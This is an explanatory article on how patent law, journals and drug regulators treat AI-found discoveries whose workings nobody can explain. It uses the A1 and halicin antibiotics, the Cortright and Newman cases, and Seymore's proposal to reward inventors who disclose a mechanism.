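# Disclosure Requirements for AI Discoveries That No Human Can Explain

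## What must be disclosed, and what can go unexplained

A disclosure requirement is a rule that obliges a discoverer to hand over information before receiving something in return, such as a patent, publication in a scientific journal or permission to sell a drug. Patent offices, journal editors and drug regulators each have their own version, and all of them now have to deal with results from AI systems, which have found antibiotics, designed proteins and proved theorems. Some of these results are unexplained discoveries, meaning that people have shown that they work but nobody can say why they work or how the system arrived at them. "Unexplained" covers several kinds of ignorance, and the institutions care about some of them much more than others.

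### One antibiotic and three gaps in knowledge

In 2026 a group led by James Collins, a bioengineer at MIT and Harvard, reported a compound named A1 that kills strains of the gonorrhea bacterium resistant to several existing drugs. Boettner's *Machine-learning how to overcome antibiotic-resistant gonorrhea* describes the search. The team tested 38,650 small molecules in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium from growing. They used the results to train a neural network, a program whose outputs depend on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. They ran the network on about 6 million further compounds, tested 213 candidates in the laboratory, and found two, A1 and MP20, that were potent, selective and slow to provoke resistance. According to a summary in Nature (2026), the researchers found MP20 only after retraining the network on another 152 molecules.

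A drug's mechanism of action is the physical or biological process by which it has its effect. The team knows a good part of this process for A1. They found that A1 binds alanine racemase, an enzyme the bacterium needs to build its cell wall, and confirmed this with genetic tools. They are still working out exactly how A1 blocks the enzyme. They know much less about MP20. Foster reports in *AI helps uncover new antibiotic candidates against drug-resistant gonorrhea* that MP20 has no single clear protein target and seems to make the bacterial membrane more permeable, by a mechanism nobody has identified.

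The steps of the search are easy to list, but they don't show which features of A1's structure made the network score it above millions of rejected compounds. The score also couldn't reveal A1's mechanism, because the training data recorded only whether bacteria grew, not which protein a molecule hit. The team had deliberately trained on whole-cell results instead of choosing a target first, so they had to identify alanine racemase afterwards in the lab.

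Another question is why the network's internal computation gives right answers at all about molecules that were not in its training data. If a chemist established that one ring of atoms accounted for A1's high score, that would explain why A1 was selected. It would not show what regularity of bacterial chemistry the weights have captured, or for which molecules that regularity breaks down.

These networks are hard to explain partly because they learn their own representation of a molecule directly from its graph of atoms and bonds, and that representation may not match any concept a chemist has. *A Computational Workflow Integrating Explainable AI and Database Mining* contrasts them with older models, which used lists of molecular features that chemists wrote by hand and could read.

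A discovery can be opaque in one of these respects and clear in another. A1 has a known target but an unexplained score, while MP20 has both an unexplained score and an unknown mechanism. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, 2025) describes a companion project that used AI to design molecules instead of searching a library for them. The Collins Lab's *Harnessing AI to discover & design novel antibiotics* lists a protein target, LptA, for one of the designs. So even an AI-designed molecule can have a fairly ordinary pharmacological explanation.

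### What a patent office requires

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention until twenty years after the filing date. Seymore (2019), in *Patenting the Unexplained*, describes the system as a trade in which the public grants exclusivity in exchange for technical knowledge that anyone may read as soon as the document is published and use freely once the patent expires.

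Section 112(a) of title 35 of the United States Code sets the disclosure requirements for a US patent. USPTO's *Rejections Under 35 U.S.C. 112(a)*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, reproduces the section in full. The specification, which is the descriptive text of the application, must contain "a written description of the invention" and explain how to make and use it, in terms "full, clear, concise, and exact" enough to enable any person skilled in the art to do so. It must also give "the best mode contemplated by the inventor", meaning the best way the inventor has in mind of carrying out the invention, though examiners rarely reject an application for omitting this. The section does not mention the reasons an invention works, and US courts have long held that an inventor need not know them.

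Examiners and judges assess the text by the abilities of the skilled person, an imaginary ordinary practitioner of the field. For A1, this would be something like a trained medicinal chemist who works with microbiologists. The applicant can leave out whatever such a person already knows.

Enablement requires the text to let the skilled person make and use the invention without undue experimentation. The phrase "undue experimentation" is not in the statute. USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* traces the test to a 1916 Supreme Court case, in which the question was whether the experiments a reader would need were unreasonable. Complicated experiments can be reasonable if people in the field routinely do them.

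Examiners decide whether experimentation is undue by weighing eight factors from *In re Wands*, a 1988 decision of the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents. The patent office had refused claims to methods of detecting a hepatitis B antigen with antibodies. The court reversed because the application gave considerable guidance, skill in the field was high and the necessary methods were well known.

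Two imaginary applications from Collins's team illustrate the factors. One claims the use of A1 against gonorrhea. The other claims the use of any compound that treats gonorrhea by blocking alanine racemase.

| Wands factor | Claim to the use of A1 | Claim to the use of any blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of the claims | One compound | An unknown number of compounds |
| Nature of the invention | A small molecule acting on a bacterium | The same |
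| State of the prior art (what the public already knows) | A1's activity against gonorrhea is new | No earlier small-molecule antibiotic for gonorrhea hit this enzyme |
| Level of skill | High | High |
| Predictability of the field | Matters little, since the team has tested A1 | Low, since nobody knows exactly how A1 blocks the enzyme |
| Direction from the inventor | The compound, a source or recipe, and a way to use it | The same, plus a test for finding others |
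| Working examples | A1 in cells and in mice | A1 only |
| Quantity of experimentation | Follow the instructions | Make and test candidates one by one |

An examiner must consider all eight factors and may not reject an application based on only one. Under the USPTO's *Guidelines for Assessing Enablement in Utility Applications and Patents* (2024), the factors still apply to every technology. On these facts, the claim to A1 looks safe, but the claim to every blocker looks weak.

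The two applications also illustrate a distinction that matters a great deal for AI-found molecules, between a species claim, which covers one member of a class, and a genus claim, which covers the whole class. *Disclosure Puzzles in Patent Law* (Masur and Ouellette, 2025) explains that inventors want genus claims because a patent confined to precisely what they made would be nearly worthless. A competitor could avoid it by changing an atom or two. But a genus claim needs support across the class, which is harder to provide without knowing the mechanism. If the team could say what a molecule must have in order to block the enzyme, a few examples might be enough, a possibility the Supreme Court left open in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Seymore uses the term "mechanistic disclosure" for a text that explains how and why the invention works, as well as how to make and use it.

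The lab describes the compounds from its screen as readily available, and nobody can patent a compound the public already has. Any real patent would therefore probably cover a use of A1 or a modified version of it, rather than A1 itself.

Written description is a separate requirement from enablement, though people often confuse the two. It requires the text to show that the inventor had the claimed invention on the filing date, which lawyers call possession. USPTO's *Guidelines for the Examination of Patent Applications* include a 1967 case, *In re Ruschig*, that illustrates the difference. The applicants had described making a compound with n-butylamine and later claimed the compound that results from using n-propylamine instead. The court agreed that the swap was easy to imagine but refused the claim because the original text never disclosed that compound.

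But an inventor can possess an invention without completely understanding it. The inventors of the antibiotic daptomycin were wrong about one aspect of its structure when they filed. The Federal Circuit still found their description adequate in 2015, because it gave enough other identifying characteristics to distinguish daptomycin from other compounds.

An applicant may include molecules that a network has scored and nobody has tested, but only as prophetic examples, which rest on predicted results. The patent office wants these written in the future or present tense so that readers do not mistake a prediction for an experiment. A claim to "every compound the network ranks highly" would face a worse problem. The office warns that describing an invention only by its function may fail where there is no known link between that function and the structure responsible for it, and an applicant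 who cannot explain the score lacks that link.

So far the invention has been a molecule, and the network has been the tool that found it. If the applicant claims the network itself, the applicant's ignorance of how it works also becomes a problem for the application. In March 2026 the law firm Sterne Kessler asked how inventors can demonstrate possession of something whose workings even they cannot understand. It also noted that two training runs with the same code and data can produce different models, so a reader who follows the instructions exactly may not get the claimed network.

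US law also requires conception, meaning that a human must have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention. This requirement affects who counts as the inventor, not what the text must contain.

European patent law calls enablement "sufficiency of disclosure" and has no best-mode rule. Under Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, the application must disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. If an application for a glue that sets only at one particular temperature omits that temperature, and a skilled chemist could not find it by routine trials, the disclosure is insufficient. Most countries have a similar rule. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, notes that national laws largely reflect Article 29.1 of the TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on the subject.

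### What editors and regulators require

Journal editors offer credit instead of a monopoly, and in exchange they want other researchers to be able to check the claim. Reproducibility is the ability of others to obtain the reported result from what the authors have made available, so what it requires depends on the result. Another laboratory can obtain A1 and repeat the growth test without using the network. To check that the network is good at finding antibiotics, the same laboratory would need much more, such as the weights, or the 38,650 measurements and the training code.

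Scientists also tend to want a reason before they believe a surprising result, whatever a journal's formal policy. Seymore's example is penicillin for stomach ulcers. Doctors first reported success with it in 1951, when the profession blamed stomach acid for ulcers and thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Without a mechanism they could accept, the doctors' colleagues dismissed antibiotics for ulcers as quackery. On Seymore's reading, an inventor could still have satisfied the enablement requirement by stating a dose and showing data from patients, without naming any bacterium. No AI was involved, and the route of discovery was known, so only the mechanism was missing.

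Before a company may sell a medicine, drug regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require proof that it is safe and does what the company says it does. Most of that proof comes from trials in patients. A1 is far from meeting that standard. Five treatments over 24 hours lowered the number of bacteria in infected mice, but existing drugs can still kill the strain tested, and the researchers say that A1 needs more validation and chemical improvement. The patent office does not require an applicant to show that an invention is completely safe, so an applicant could get a patent on a use of A1 years before a regulator had anything to evaluate.

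### Keeping quiet, and finding out

A discoverer can also keep a discovery as a trade secret instead of patenting it. A trade secret is valuable information that the law protects for as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Seymore's examples are the formula for Coca-Cola's syrup and Google's search algorithm. Unlike a patent, this protection can last forever, but it ends if the secret gets out. Trade secrecy suits AI discovery fairly well because a company could patent and sell a molecule while keeping the network that found it on its own servers. Having the pill does not help anyone reconstruct the network's weights.

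A company may keep a model's weights secret without knowing why they work. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is withholding an explanation or doesn't have one. Ordering it to publish the weights would end the secrecy but would not explain why they work.

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained model has learned and why it gives the outputs it does. With a network like the one that found A1, a researcher might delete one group of atoms at a time from the input and measure how far the score falls. The result is a guess about why A1 scored well. To find out whether the same atoms matter to the bacterium, a chemist has to make the altered molecule and test it on live gonorrhea bacteria in a dish.

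## An ointment for baldness: patents without an explanation

Bag Balm is an ointment that has been sold since 1899 for irritated cow udders. In 1992 Joyce Cortright applied for a US patent on rubbing it into bald scalps. She had results from three people and two untested guesses about why it worked. The Federal Circuit decided her appeal in *In Re Joyce A. Cortright* (1999), which Seymore treats as the best modern illustration of the rule that an inventor need not know how or why an invention works. The appeal concerned two of her claims, and she won on claim 1 and lost on claim 15.

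### One claim allowed, one refused

Claim 1 covers treating baldness by rubbing in an ointment that contains 0.3% of an antimicrobial, 8-hydroxyquinoline sulfate, in a base of petroleum jelly and lanolin. It does not specify how the hair grows back. Claim 15 covers the same ointment but also requires the active ingredient to reach the papilla, a small structure at the base of the hair follicle, and offset the effects of a reduced supply of male hormone there.

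The examiner refused both claims because people in the field generally thought baldness incurable, and asked for clinical evidence. The patent office's appeal board overruled the examiner on that point but objected instead that Cortright's text did not enable the claims. For claim 1, the board's final reason concerned the reported results more than the mechanism. The board read "restore hair growth" as a promise of a full head of hair, and Cortright had reported only "fuzz", some filling-in, and in one case three times as much growth as two months earlier.

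The Federal Circuit looked at how earlier patents had used the phrase "restore hair growth." The inventor of a Dead Sea mud treatment, for example, had claimed to restore hair growth and reported about 25% regrowth in one man. The judges concluded that a skilled person would take the phrase to mean more hair, not all of it. Cortright had specified a dose of about a teaspoon a day and a time of about a month, so a reader could follow her instructions without experimenting. The court reversed the refusal, and the office issued the patent in March 2000 with a single claim.

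On claim 15, the board did object that Cortright had no evidence that the hormonal effect, rather than something else, made the hair grow. The court called this a mistake, because an inventor does not have to "correctly set forth, or even know, how or why the invention works". It still upheld the refusal, because Cortright had written only that she "surmises" that the ingredient reaches the papilla. She reported no observation of it getting there or of any hormonal effect, and the judges were not persuaded that a skilled reader would necessarily infer either from what she did report.

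So the sentence that lawyers quote from *Cortright* appears in the discussion of the claim she lost. The two results are consistent because an inventor may be ignorant of the mechanism as long as she does not claim it. Once she writes it into the claim, it becomes an element of the invention, just like the 0.3% concentration, and she has to support it. The same court applied similar logic in *Union Carbide v. Shell Oil* (2002), holding that the rule about ignorance did not excuse a patent owner from proving every element of its claim.

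The MIT group could therefore claim the use of MP20 against gonorrhea without knowing what the compound does to the bacterial membrane. If they claimed killing the bacterium by a named effect on the membrane, they would need to have observed that effect, or at least to have given a skilled reader good grounds to expect it.

### How the rule developed

The U.S. Supreme Court had already accepted in 1887 that an inventor might not know the scientific principle behind an invention, and it stated the point more fully in *Diamond Rubber Company of New York v. Consolidated Rubber Tire Company* (1911). Arthur Grant had patented a rubber carriage tire that sat in a flared metal channel, held by two wires and no cement. The patent's owners said that a sideways blow could tip the tire slightly out of its seat, and that it then settled back by itself. The company that had copied the tire denied that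 it could do this, and added that Grant had not mentioned the ability in his patent or known about it.

The Court upheld the patent. Justice McKenna wrote that an inventor may be "baldly empirical, seeing nothing beyond his experiments and the result", but must describe the invention clearly enough for skilled people to use it and not leave them a puzzle to solve by experiment.

In a less quoted passage that follows this classic statement of the rule, the justices doubted that Grant was ignorant. They found it difficult to suppose that someone could build a successful device without understanding how it operated, and they conceded that their discussion might be broader than the rubber company's argument required.

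The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals restated the rule and its condition in *In re Libby* (1958), saying that a patentee need not understand the underlying science "so long as he makes a sufficient disclosure" for skilled people to practice the invention. Seymore notes that the Federal Circuit, which took over the court's patent appeals after Congress abolished it in 1982, adopted its decisions as binding precedent.

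### When the result is hard to believe

The *Cortright* judges were quoting the Federal Circuit's *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), another case that the inventor lost. Joseph Newman wanted a patent on a machine that he said put out more energy than it took in. He attributed the surplus to "gyroscopic type energy particles" in the machine's atoms. The patent office called the device a perpetual motion machine and refused the patent.

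Newman sued, and the trial court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reviews evidence for a judge. The master was skeptical of Newman's theory but thought the evidence that his prototype worked was "overwhelming", and concluded that Newman deserved a patent if he met the other requirements. This conclusion followed the rule about ignorance. The patent office objected strongly, and the court eventually ordered Newman to give a machine to the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, for testing.

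NBS's *Report of Tests on Joseph Newman's Device* (1986) describes experiments from March to June of that year. Input power exceeded output power under every condition the engineers tried, and efficiency ranged from 27 to 77 percent. Nobody had asked them to examine Newman's theory. The trial court then refused the patent, and the Federal Circuit affirmed. The theory was probably hopeless, but Newman lost because the machine did not do what he claimed.

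Newman lost in Europe on different grounds. In the European Patent Office's *T 5/86* (1988), his representative argued that the right to a patent did not depend on a correct theory. The board of appeal decided the case on sufficiency of disclosure. The representative had explained that the effect depended on reversing the current before it had travelled the length of the machine's coil. The board calculated that, at the rotor speed in the application, this would require at least 10,000 kilometers of wire, and that the coils Newman had described were several orders of magnitude too short. A skilled person could not find a working coil by reasonable trial and error. Newman's sworn statements that the machine worked did not help, because none of them explained how to build it.

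Newman's machine was an extreme case, and most applicants never have to prove anything this way. The US patent office must first presume that the applicant's statements are true. It can challenge them only with evidence that a skilled person would reasonably doubt the result, and the applicant must then provide proof. An examiner may have grounds for doubt if the applicant describes what the Federal Circuit calls "an inherently unbelievable undertaking" or relies on implausible science.

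What counts as unbelievable changes over time. In 1940 a US court upheld the refusal of a patent on a baldness treatment because people generally considered such preparations a fraud on the public. By the time of Cortright's appeal, doctors recognized Rogaine and Propecia as effective, and the patent office had granted about a hundred patents on baldness treatments, including ones based on emu oil and on potato peelings. That record made the fuzz she reported believable without any theory of how her ointment worked.

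Explanations still matter a little here, because an accepted mechanism helps make a surprising result credible. The inventor in Seymore's penicillin example might well have met a doubtful examiner, and would then have needed patient data to persuade them. An AI-found antibiotic would face less doubt, because it is not surprising that a new molecule kills bacteria in a dish.

### Why the law tolerates ignorance

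The main justification for the rule is that it lets inventors file early. Courts describe early public disclosure as a basic aim of the patent system, and earlier filing usually leads to earlier disclosure because the patent office usually publishes an application eighteen months after filing. Inventors also have a reason to file early, since under the America Invents Act of 2011 the first inventor to file generally gets the patent, regardless of who invented first. Under the office's manual, a drug applicant does not need tests in living animals or people if the laboratory evidence correlates reasonably with the claimed treatment.

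If the law demanded a mechanism, some inventors would file years later and others would keep their inventions secret. Aspirin shows how long the wait could be. Bayer's US patent was granted in 1900 and expired in 1917, but John Vane did not work out how aspirin relieves pain until 1971. Seymore also cites acetaminophen, which doctors first used in 1894. Researchers had still not agreed on its mechanism in 2014.

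The history of aspirin can also support the opposite view. Vane's discovery led to much further research, including work on preventing heart attacks and strokes. If someone had found the mechanism in 1920, patients might have benefited decades sooner. Early filing got the recipe to the public quickly but gave nobody a particular reason to look for the explanation.

### Seymore's criticism

Seymore, a professor of law and chemistry, objects that the rule treats two different kinds of invention alike. He calls an invention transparent if a skilled person who sees it can readily make, use and understand it. A paper clip is transparent. It grips because its wire is springy, which a physics textbook explains with Hooke's law, F = −kX, where F is the force, X is how far the wire is stretched and k is a constant for the object. Making the inventor write this down would be pointless. Inspecting an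 opaque invention, such as most drugs, does not show how it works. Cortright's patent identifies the active ingredient in Bag Balm, but a reader who wants to know why it grows hair has to experiment.

That leaves the public to work out why the invention works, and patent law can make this harder. A patent owner can exclude even people who only want to study the invention. US courts have recognized an exception for experiments since 1813, but the Federal Circuit nearly eliminated it in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), which held that research furthering an institution's legitimate business does not qualify, even if the institution is a university with no commercial purpose. A scientist curious about Bag Balm could test it on animals, but would probably need Cortright's permission to test it on human scalps. Patent owners rarely sue academics, so the problem is less severe in practice than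 the doctrine suggests, but a company's researchers have less reason to expect that they won't be sued.

Seymore accepts the argument about delay and secrecy, so he proposes two tiers instead of compulsory explanation. An inventor who explains only how to make and use the invention would still get a patent, as now. An inventor who also discloses the mechanism would have a better case for a broader claim.

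He illustrates this with three claims for the penicillin treatment. The narrowest covers penicillin, the middle one covers the penams (antibiotics that share penicillin's core structure), and the broadest covers every beta-lactam antibiotic, a class of thousands of compounds. If the inventor knows only that penicillin cures ulcers, Seymore expects just the narrowest claim to survive, because a skilled person has no reason to think the related compounds would work too. Even small chemical claims can fail on this ground. In *In re Soll* (1938), a court held that one working example did not support a claim to four compounds.

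Now suppose the inventor identifies the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* as the cause and shows that penicillin disrupts the building of its cell wall. A skilled person can then predict which related compounds should work. Seymore thinks the inventor could plausibly get the penam claim and part of the beta-lactam claim. The incentive to explain how an invention works may have grown since he wrote, because the Supreme Court struck down broad antibody claims for lack of enablement in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023).

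The other half of the proposal targets inventors who decline the offer. Anyone could make or use the patented invention to find out how it works, if the findings were on their way to publication. This defense to infringement would not be available if the inventor had already disclosed the mechanism. Seymore's precedent is a 1984 law that lets companies use patented inventions to produce data for drug regulators.

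### Objections and replies

Some inventions may be too difficult to understand, as acetaminophen has been so far. Seymore answers that his scheme is optional, so an inventor who can't find the mechanism keeps the ordinary patent and must justify any broad claim in some other way. Outsiders who try in good faith to find the mechanism and fail could still use the defense. This seems to answer the objection, since nobody is worse off when a mechanism is hard to find.

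Risky disclosures are a harder problem. An inventor may want to keep the mechanism from competitors, or may fear learning that the drug is unsafe, which could prevent its approval. A detailed explanation can also lead a court to read the claims narrowly, and it can count against the inventor's own later applications for improvements. Seymore again replies that inventors may stay silent. That protects them, but those with the most to hide will then take the basic patent and explain nothing. Only his proposed defense for outside researchers addresses those cases, which makes it more important than his offer of broader claims.

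Inventors may also disclose mechanisms that turn out to be wrong. Patent owners can correct honest errors by having the patent office reissue the patent, and courts can refuse to enforce a patent if the applicant made up a mechanism to win a broad claim. But competitors may spend years avoiding territory the inventor never deserved before either remedy takes effect. Cortright offered both a hormonal and an antimicrobial theory in the same sentence. Under Seymore's scheme, an examiner would have to decide whether such a theory had enough evidence to earn the inventor anything.

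That adds to the office's workload. Examiners had between eight and twenty-five hours per application, according to a 2003 government report that Seymore cites. He argues that they know their fields well enough to spot an implausible mechanism, and that the additional information would help them judge the rest of the application. His argument is less convincing for mechanisms that are plausible but false, which even specialists can take years to rule out.

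### Permanent ignorance and inventions in bulk

If nobody will ever explain an invention, early filing loses one of its benefits, because publishing the recipe sooner no longer brings an explanation sooner. But the case against requiring a mechanism gets stronger, since the inventor could never supply one and would have to either keep the invention secret or give up on it. The recipe is also still useful without an explanation. Anyone could make aspirin after 1917 without knowing how it worked. Not requiring a mechanism is much harder to defend when the inventor could have found it with modest effort and didn't try, but an examiner usually cannot tell these two situations apart at the time of filing.

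Machines that produce many unexplained inventions are a more serious challenge. Seymore's 2019 article does not discuss them, and the justices of 1911 could hardly imagine even one inventor who did not understand his own device. A company with a good neural network might have hundreds of promising molecules whose mechanisms it has not studied. While it spends months explaining one, a rival might file first on the others. Conception does not require a theory either. In *The Invention Myth* (2025), Seymore explains that courts treat a chemist who makes a substance by accident as having conceived it once its identity is known.

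At present the narrowness of unexplained claims limits the damage, since a competitor can move to a neighboring compound. But a network makes the neighbors easy to find, so the company could file on each of them and build up something close to a broad claim without providing the understanding a broad claim would require. It would still have to pay for each application and give credible grounds for thinking each compound works, which may deter most companies. Examiners would need 8,000 to 25,000 hours to review a thousand applications at the rates Seymore cites.

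It is reasonable to argue that none of this should change the rule for drugs, because drug patents largely pay for the trials that come after discovery, and those trials are no cheaper when a network finds the molecule. But bulk discovery weakens Seymore's main incentive, since a company that can patent similar molecules one at a time has less need for a broader claim. The defense for outside researchers would be less affected because it does not depend on what the company wants. It would be limited by the number of laboratories willing to work on somebody else's molecules.

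## Halicin: an antibiotic found by a neural network

Halicin is a small molecule that kills many kinds of bacteria, including some that resist most existing drugs. Chemists first studied it, under the name SU3327, as a possible diabetes treatment. It became a candidate antibiotic after a neural network trained on laboratory tests of other compounds gave it a high score. Stokes, Yang and colleagues reported the work, which Collins led with the computer scientist Regina Barzilay, in *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (2020). MIT and the Broad Institute also applied for a patent, so one can compare what the team knew about halicin with what the application claimed.

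### How the network chose it

The team began with 1,760 molecules from a library of approved drugs and 800 natural products from plants, animals and microbes, which came to 2,335 compounds after removing duplicates. They added each one to a culture of the gut bacterium *E. coli* and counted it as a hit if it cut growth by at least 80 percent. About one in twenty did. They trained the network on these yes-or-no results and no other biological data.

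The network treats a molecule as a graph of atoms joined by bonds. It starts with simple facts about each atom and bond, then passes "messages" along the bonds. In each round, it updates each bond's message with those of neighboring bonds, so the message describes a larger piece of the molecule. After the five rounds specified in the patent application, a message carries information from roughly five bonds away. The network combines the messages into one list of numbers for the whole molecule, to which the team added properties calculated by standard chemistry software. From these, the network produces a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the molecule stops *E. coli* from growing. On test data, the network scored a randomly chosen active compound higher than a randomly chosen inactive one about 90 percent of the time.

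The team then used twenty versions of the network, each trained on a different split of the data, to rank the molecules in the Drug Repurposing Hub. This library holds 6,111 molecules that researchers have investigated for human diseases. The team tested the 99 highest-scoring molecules that were not in the training set, and 51 of them stopped bacterial growth. Only two of the 63 lowest-scoring molecules did.

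People made the final choice, looking for a compound that was still in development, did not resemble the training molecules and had low toxicity as predicted by a second neural network. Halicin was the one that met all three criteria. The first network had ranked it only 89th, so its score gave no reason to prefer halicin to the 88 molecules above it.

The rank also depended heavily on the type of model. Of the five alternatives the team compared, one ranked halicin 61st and the other four ranked it between 273rd and 1,987th. A group that had used one of those four and tested its top 99 would have missed halicin. Anyone can check that halicin kills bacteria, but someone who tried to repeat the discovery with a slightly different method could easily fail.

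In a further search, the network scored 9,997 compounds collected for work on tuberculosis and gave none a score above about 0.37. The team tested the 200 highest-scoring compounds and the 100 lowest, and none worked against *E. coli*. After more training, the network scored over 107 million molecules from the public database ZINC15 in four days. The team tested 23 that had high scores and little resemblance to known antibiotics, and eight stopped the growth of at least one species of bacteria. Stokes and colleagues caution that the network's accuracy falls as molecules become less like those in its training data.

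Halicin had large effects in two small mouse experiments. In one, the team infected skin wounds with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that the usual drugs do not kill. An hour later, they began applying a moisturizing cream containing 0.5% halicin, several times over a day. Wounds treated with plain cream reached about 100 million bacteria per gram. In five of the six mice that got halicin, the count was too low to detect, and in the sixth it was about 100,000. In the other, four mice with a gut infection of *Clostridioides difficile* received halicin by mouth, and all four were free of the bacterium within 96 hours. Metronidazole, a standard treatment, cleared the infection no faster than an inactive solution did.

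### Working out the mechanism afterwards

As with A1, the network's score did not identify a target, and Stokes and colleagues started looking for the mechanism only once they knew that halicin worked. They first tried the common method of exposing bacteria to a drug until resistant mutants appear and then identifying the mutated gene, which often encodes the target. No resistant *E. coli* appeared after thirty days of exposure in liquid or seven days on solid medium. That is encouraging in a drug, but it gave the team no clue to the target.

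The team then found that bacteria exposed to halicin turned down genes for swimming and turned up genes for managing iron. Earlier research had linked reduced swimming to a loss of the energy that bacteria store across their membranes, so they suspected that halicin was draining this energy.

Bacteria store it by pumping protons out of the cell. The resulting proton motive force has two components, a voltage across the membrane and a difference in acidity between the two sides (ΔpH). If one component falls, the cell can make up for it by raising the other. Several experiments suggested that halicin destroys the acidity difference:

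- Halicin became weaker as the team made the surrounding medium less acidic.
- The team used a dye that collects in the membrane when the voltage rises and glows less as it accumulates. Polymyxin B, a drug that damages the membrane, released the dye and made the sample brighter. Halicin immediately made it dimmer, which is what one would expect if the acidity difference had collapsed and the cells had raised the voltage in response.
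- Halicin interfered with tetracycline, an antibiotic that relies on the acidity difference to enter the cell. It strengthened kanamycin, whose entry depends mostly on the voltage.

The Collins Lab's project page simplifies when it says that halicin collapses the membrane potential. The term usually means the voltage across the membrane, and the dye experiment suggests that halicin increases this voltage.

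There is good evidence of what halicin does to the cell, but weaker evidence of how. The team suggested that halicin binds iron before it reaches the membrane, partly because adding iron made it more potent. The results are consistent with this binding but do not demonstrate it.

### What the application claims

*In Silico Discovery of Effective Antimicrobials* (Collins, Barzilay and colleagues, 2022) lists five human inventors. It followed two provisional patent filings, which secure an early date and give the applicant a year to file a full application. The first was made in September 2019 and the second on February 7, 2020, thirteen days before the paper appeared. The full application came in September 2020, one day before the first filing's one-year deadline.

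The patent office published the application in September 2022 as US 2022/0310198. It has twenty active claims, and the applicants had canceled another thirteen. None of the active claims mentions protons, membranes or any other mechanism. This is prudent under *Cortright*, because the applicants do not have to prove a mechanism they have not claimed.

| Claims | What they cover | What a skilled person needs |
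|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Halicin plus a carrier, for treating or preventing infection | Halicin, a carrier such as a cream, and an effective dose |
| 5–9 | The same kind of product with more than a dozen other compounds, or with any compound in one of the application's figures | A source or recipe for each compound |
| 11–14, in part | Treating or preventing an infection with halicin or one of the others | A dose, a way to give it, and good reason to expect it to work |
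| 11 and 17–23, in part | Predicting antimicrobial activity with a trained model | Molecules with known activity, a learning algorithm and a laboratory |

A skilled person can easily carry out claims 1 to 4 by buying halicin and mixing it into a cream, without knowing what it does to a bacterium. Claim 4 is the weakest because its list of several dozen microbes includes *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, against which Stokes and colleagues found that halicin did not work. They suspected that the drug could not get through the bacterium's cell membrane. The list also includes fungi, such as *Candida auris*, while the published results concern bacteria. A claim can survive if a few of the items it covers fail, as long as a skilled person can tell which ones without undue experimentation.

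Knowing the mechanism would help the applicants here. Many kinds of bacteria depend on the proton motive force, so a skilled reader who knew that halicin disrupts it would have much more reason to expect a broad effect than one who knew only that halicin killed *E. coli*.

Claims 5 to 9 list compounds one by one instead of claiming a class. A class was hard to define because the team deliberately chose molecules unlike known antibiotics and ended up with a varied collection that had no common structure to claim. One of the best ZINC15 compounds scored only about 0.16 for similarity to its nearest known antibiotic, on a scale where 1 means the two match on every feature compared. The paper also says much less about how these compounds work than about how halicin works.

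Claim 11 covers treatment, but its last part covers a procedure for finding antimicrobials. The procedure is to train a model on molecules with known activity, apply it to a second set, check the predictions, update the model with the results and apply it to new molecules. Claim 22 specifies the message-passing network, and claim 23 gives its settings, including the five rounds.

A skilled person could follow this procedure without the team's weights, because training a model is one of the claimed steps. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since the final product is a list of molecules "predicted to possess antimicrobial activity", which a poor model can produce as easily as a good one. Not knowing why the network works is therefore no obstacle to enablement. The breadth of the claim is a bigger risk. It covers any machine-learning algorithm and any microbe, so an examiner may well find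 that earlier researchers had already done the same thing, or that the claim covers only an abstract idea, which can't be patented under US law.

A July 2024 copy of the record shows a published application but no granted patent, so the claims show what MIT and the Broad Institute asked for, not what the patent office accepted.

### What is left to claim in a known molecule

The drug database of NCATS (2025), a center of the US National Institutes of Health, links SU3327 to a 2009 paper on a family of enzyme inhibitors. Laboratories can also buy the compound, which TCI Chemicals' catalog page *SU 3327* lists at €72 for one milligram. So, as with A1, nobody could have patented the molecule itself.

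The new use is the easiest thing to claim. US patent law defines a patentable process to include "a new use of a known" composition, so the part of claim 11 that covers giving halicin to someone with an infection doesn't depend on the molecule being new. Claim 1 is more vulnerable because it covers a product. The title of the 2009 paper describes its inhibitors as active in living animals. If those researchers had already given mice SU3327 in a suitable liquid, an examiner could say that the product in claim 1 is old and that intending it for infections doesn't make it new. European law is more generous and lets an applicant claim a known substance for a specific new medical use, although it doesn't allow patents on methods of treatment.

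A patent on a use is worth less than one on the molecule. A use patent would not stop TCI from selling SU3327 to laboratories, and it would be harder to enforce if the same molecule also became a diabetes drug. The team could get stronger protection by patenting a modified version of halicin, if it was new and not obvious. Understanding the mechanism would help the chemists choose which version to make.

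### Molecules that a model designed

Halicin's patent position was weak because researchers found it by searching existing compound libraries. Krishnan's 2025 study avoided this problem by designing new molecules with generative models. Its compounds, NG1 and DN1, were probably new enough for an applicant to claim the molecules themselves.

To get NG1, the team scored about 45 million molecular fragments for activity against the gonorrhea bacterium. They tested 66 existing molecules that contained promising fragments, and seven worked. A fragment found in two of those seven became the starting point for two programs. The first program repeatedly added, swapped or removed groups of atoms, keeping only high-scoring results. The second built molecules outward from the fragment atom by atom. Together they produced more than seven million candidates, which filters cut to 963.

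The team tried to synthesize 27 of the molecules and succeeded with two. One of them, NG1, stopped the growth of gonorrhea bacteria at 0.5 micrograms per milliliter, and the other had no effect.

As with halicin, the researchers looked for a mechanism after the tests. They found that NG1 damaged the bacterium's outer membrane, but this did not identify its target. They then used the PISA assay, which measures changes in how easily heat makes proteins clump together and drop out of solution. A molecule that binds to a protein often causes such a change, and the assay covers thousands of proteins at once. LptA, which helps move fatty sugar molecules to the outer membrane, stood out clearly. Bacteria exposed to NG1 also increased expression of the gene for LptA, and NG1 worked especially well alongside polymyxin B, which binds to the same fatty sugars. Krishnan concludes that the evidence "strongly"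 suggests LptA is the main target.

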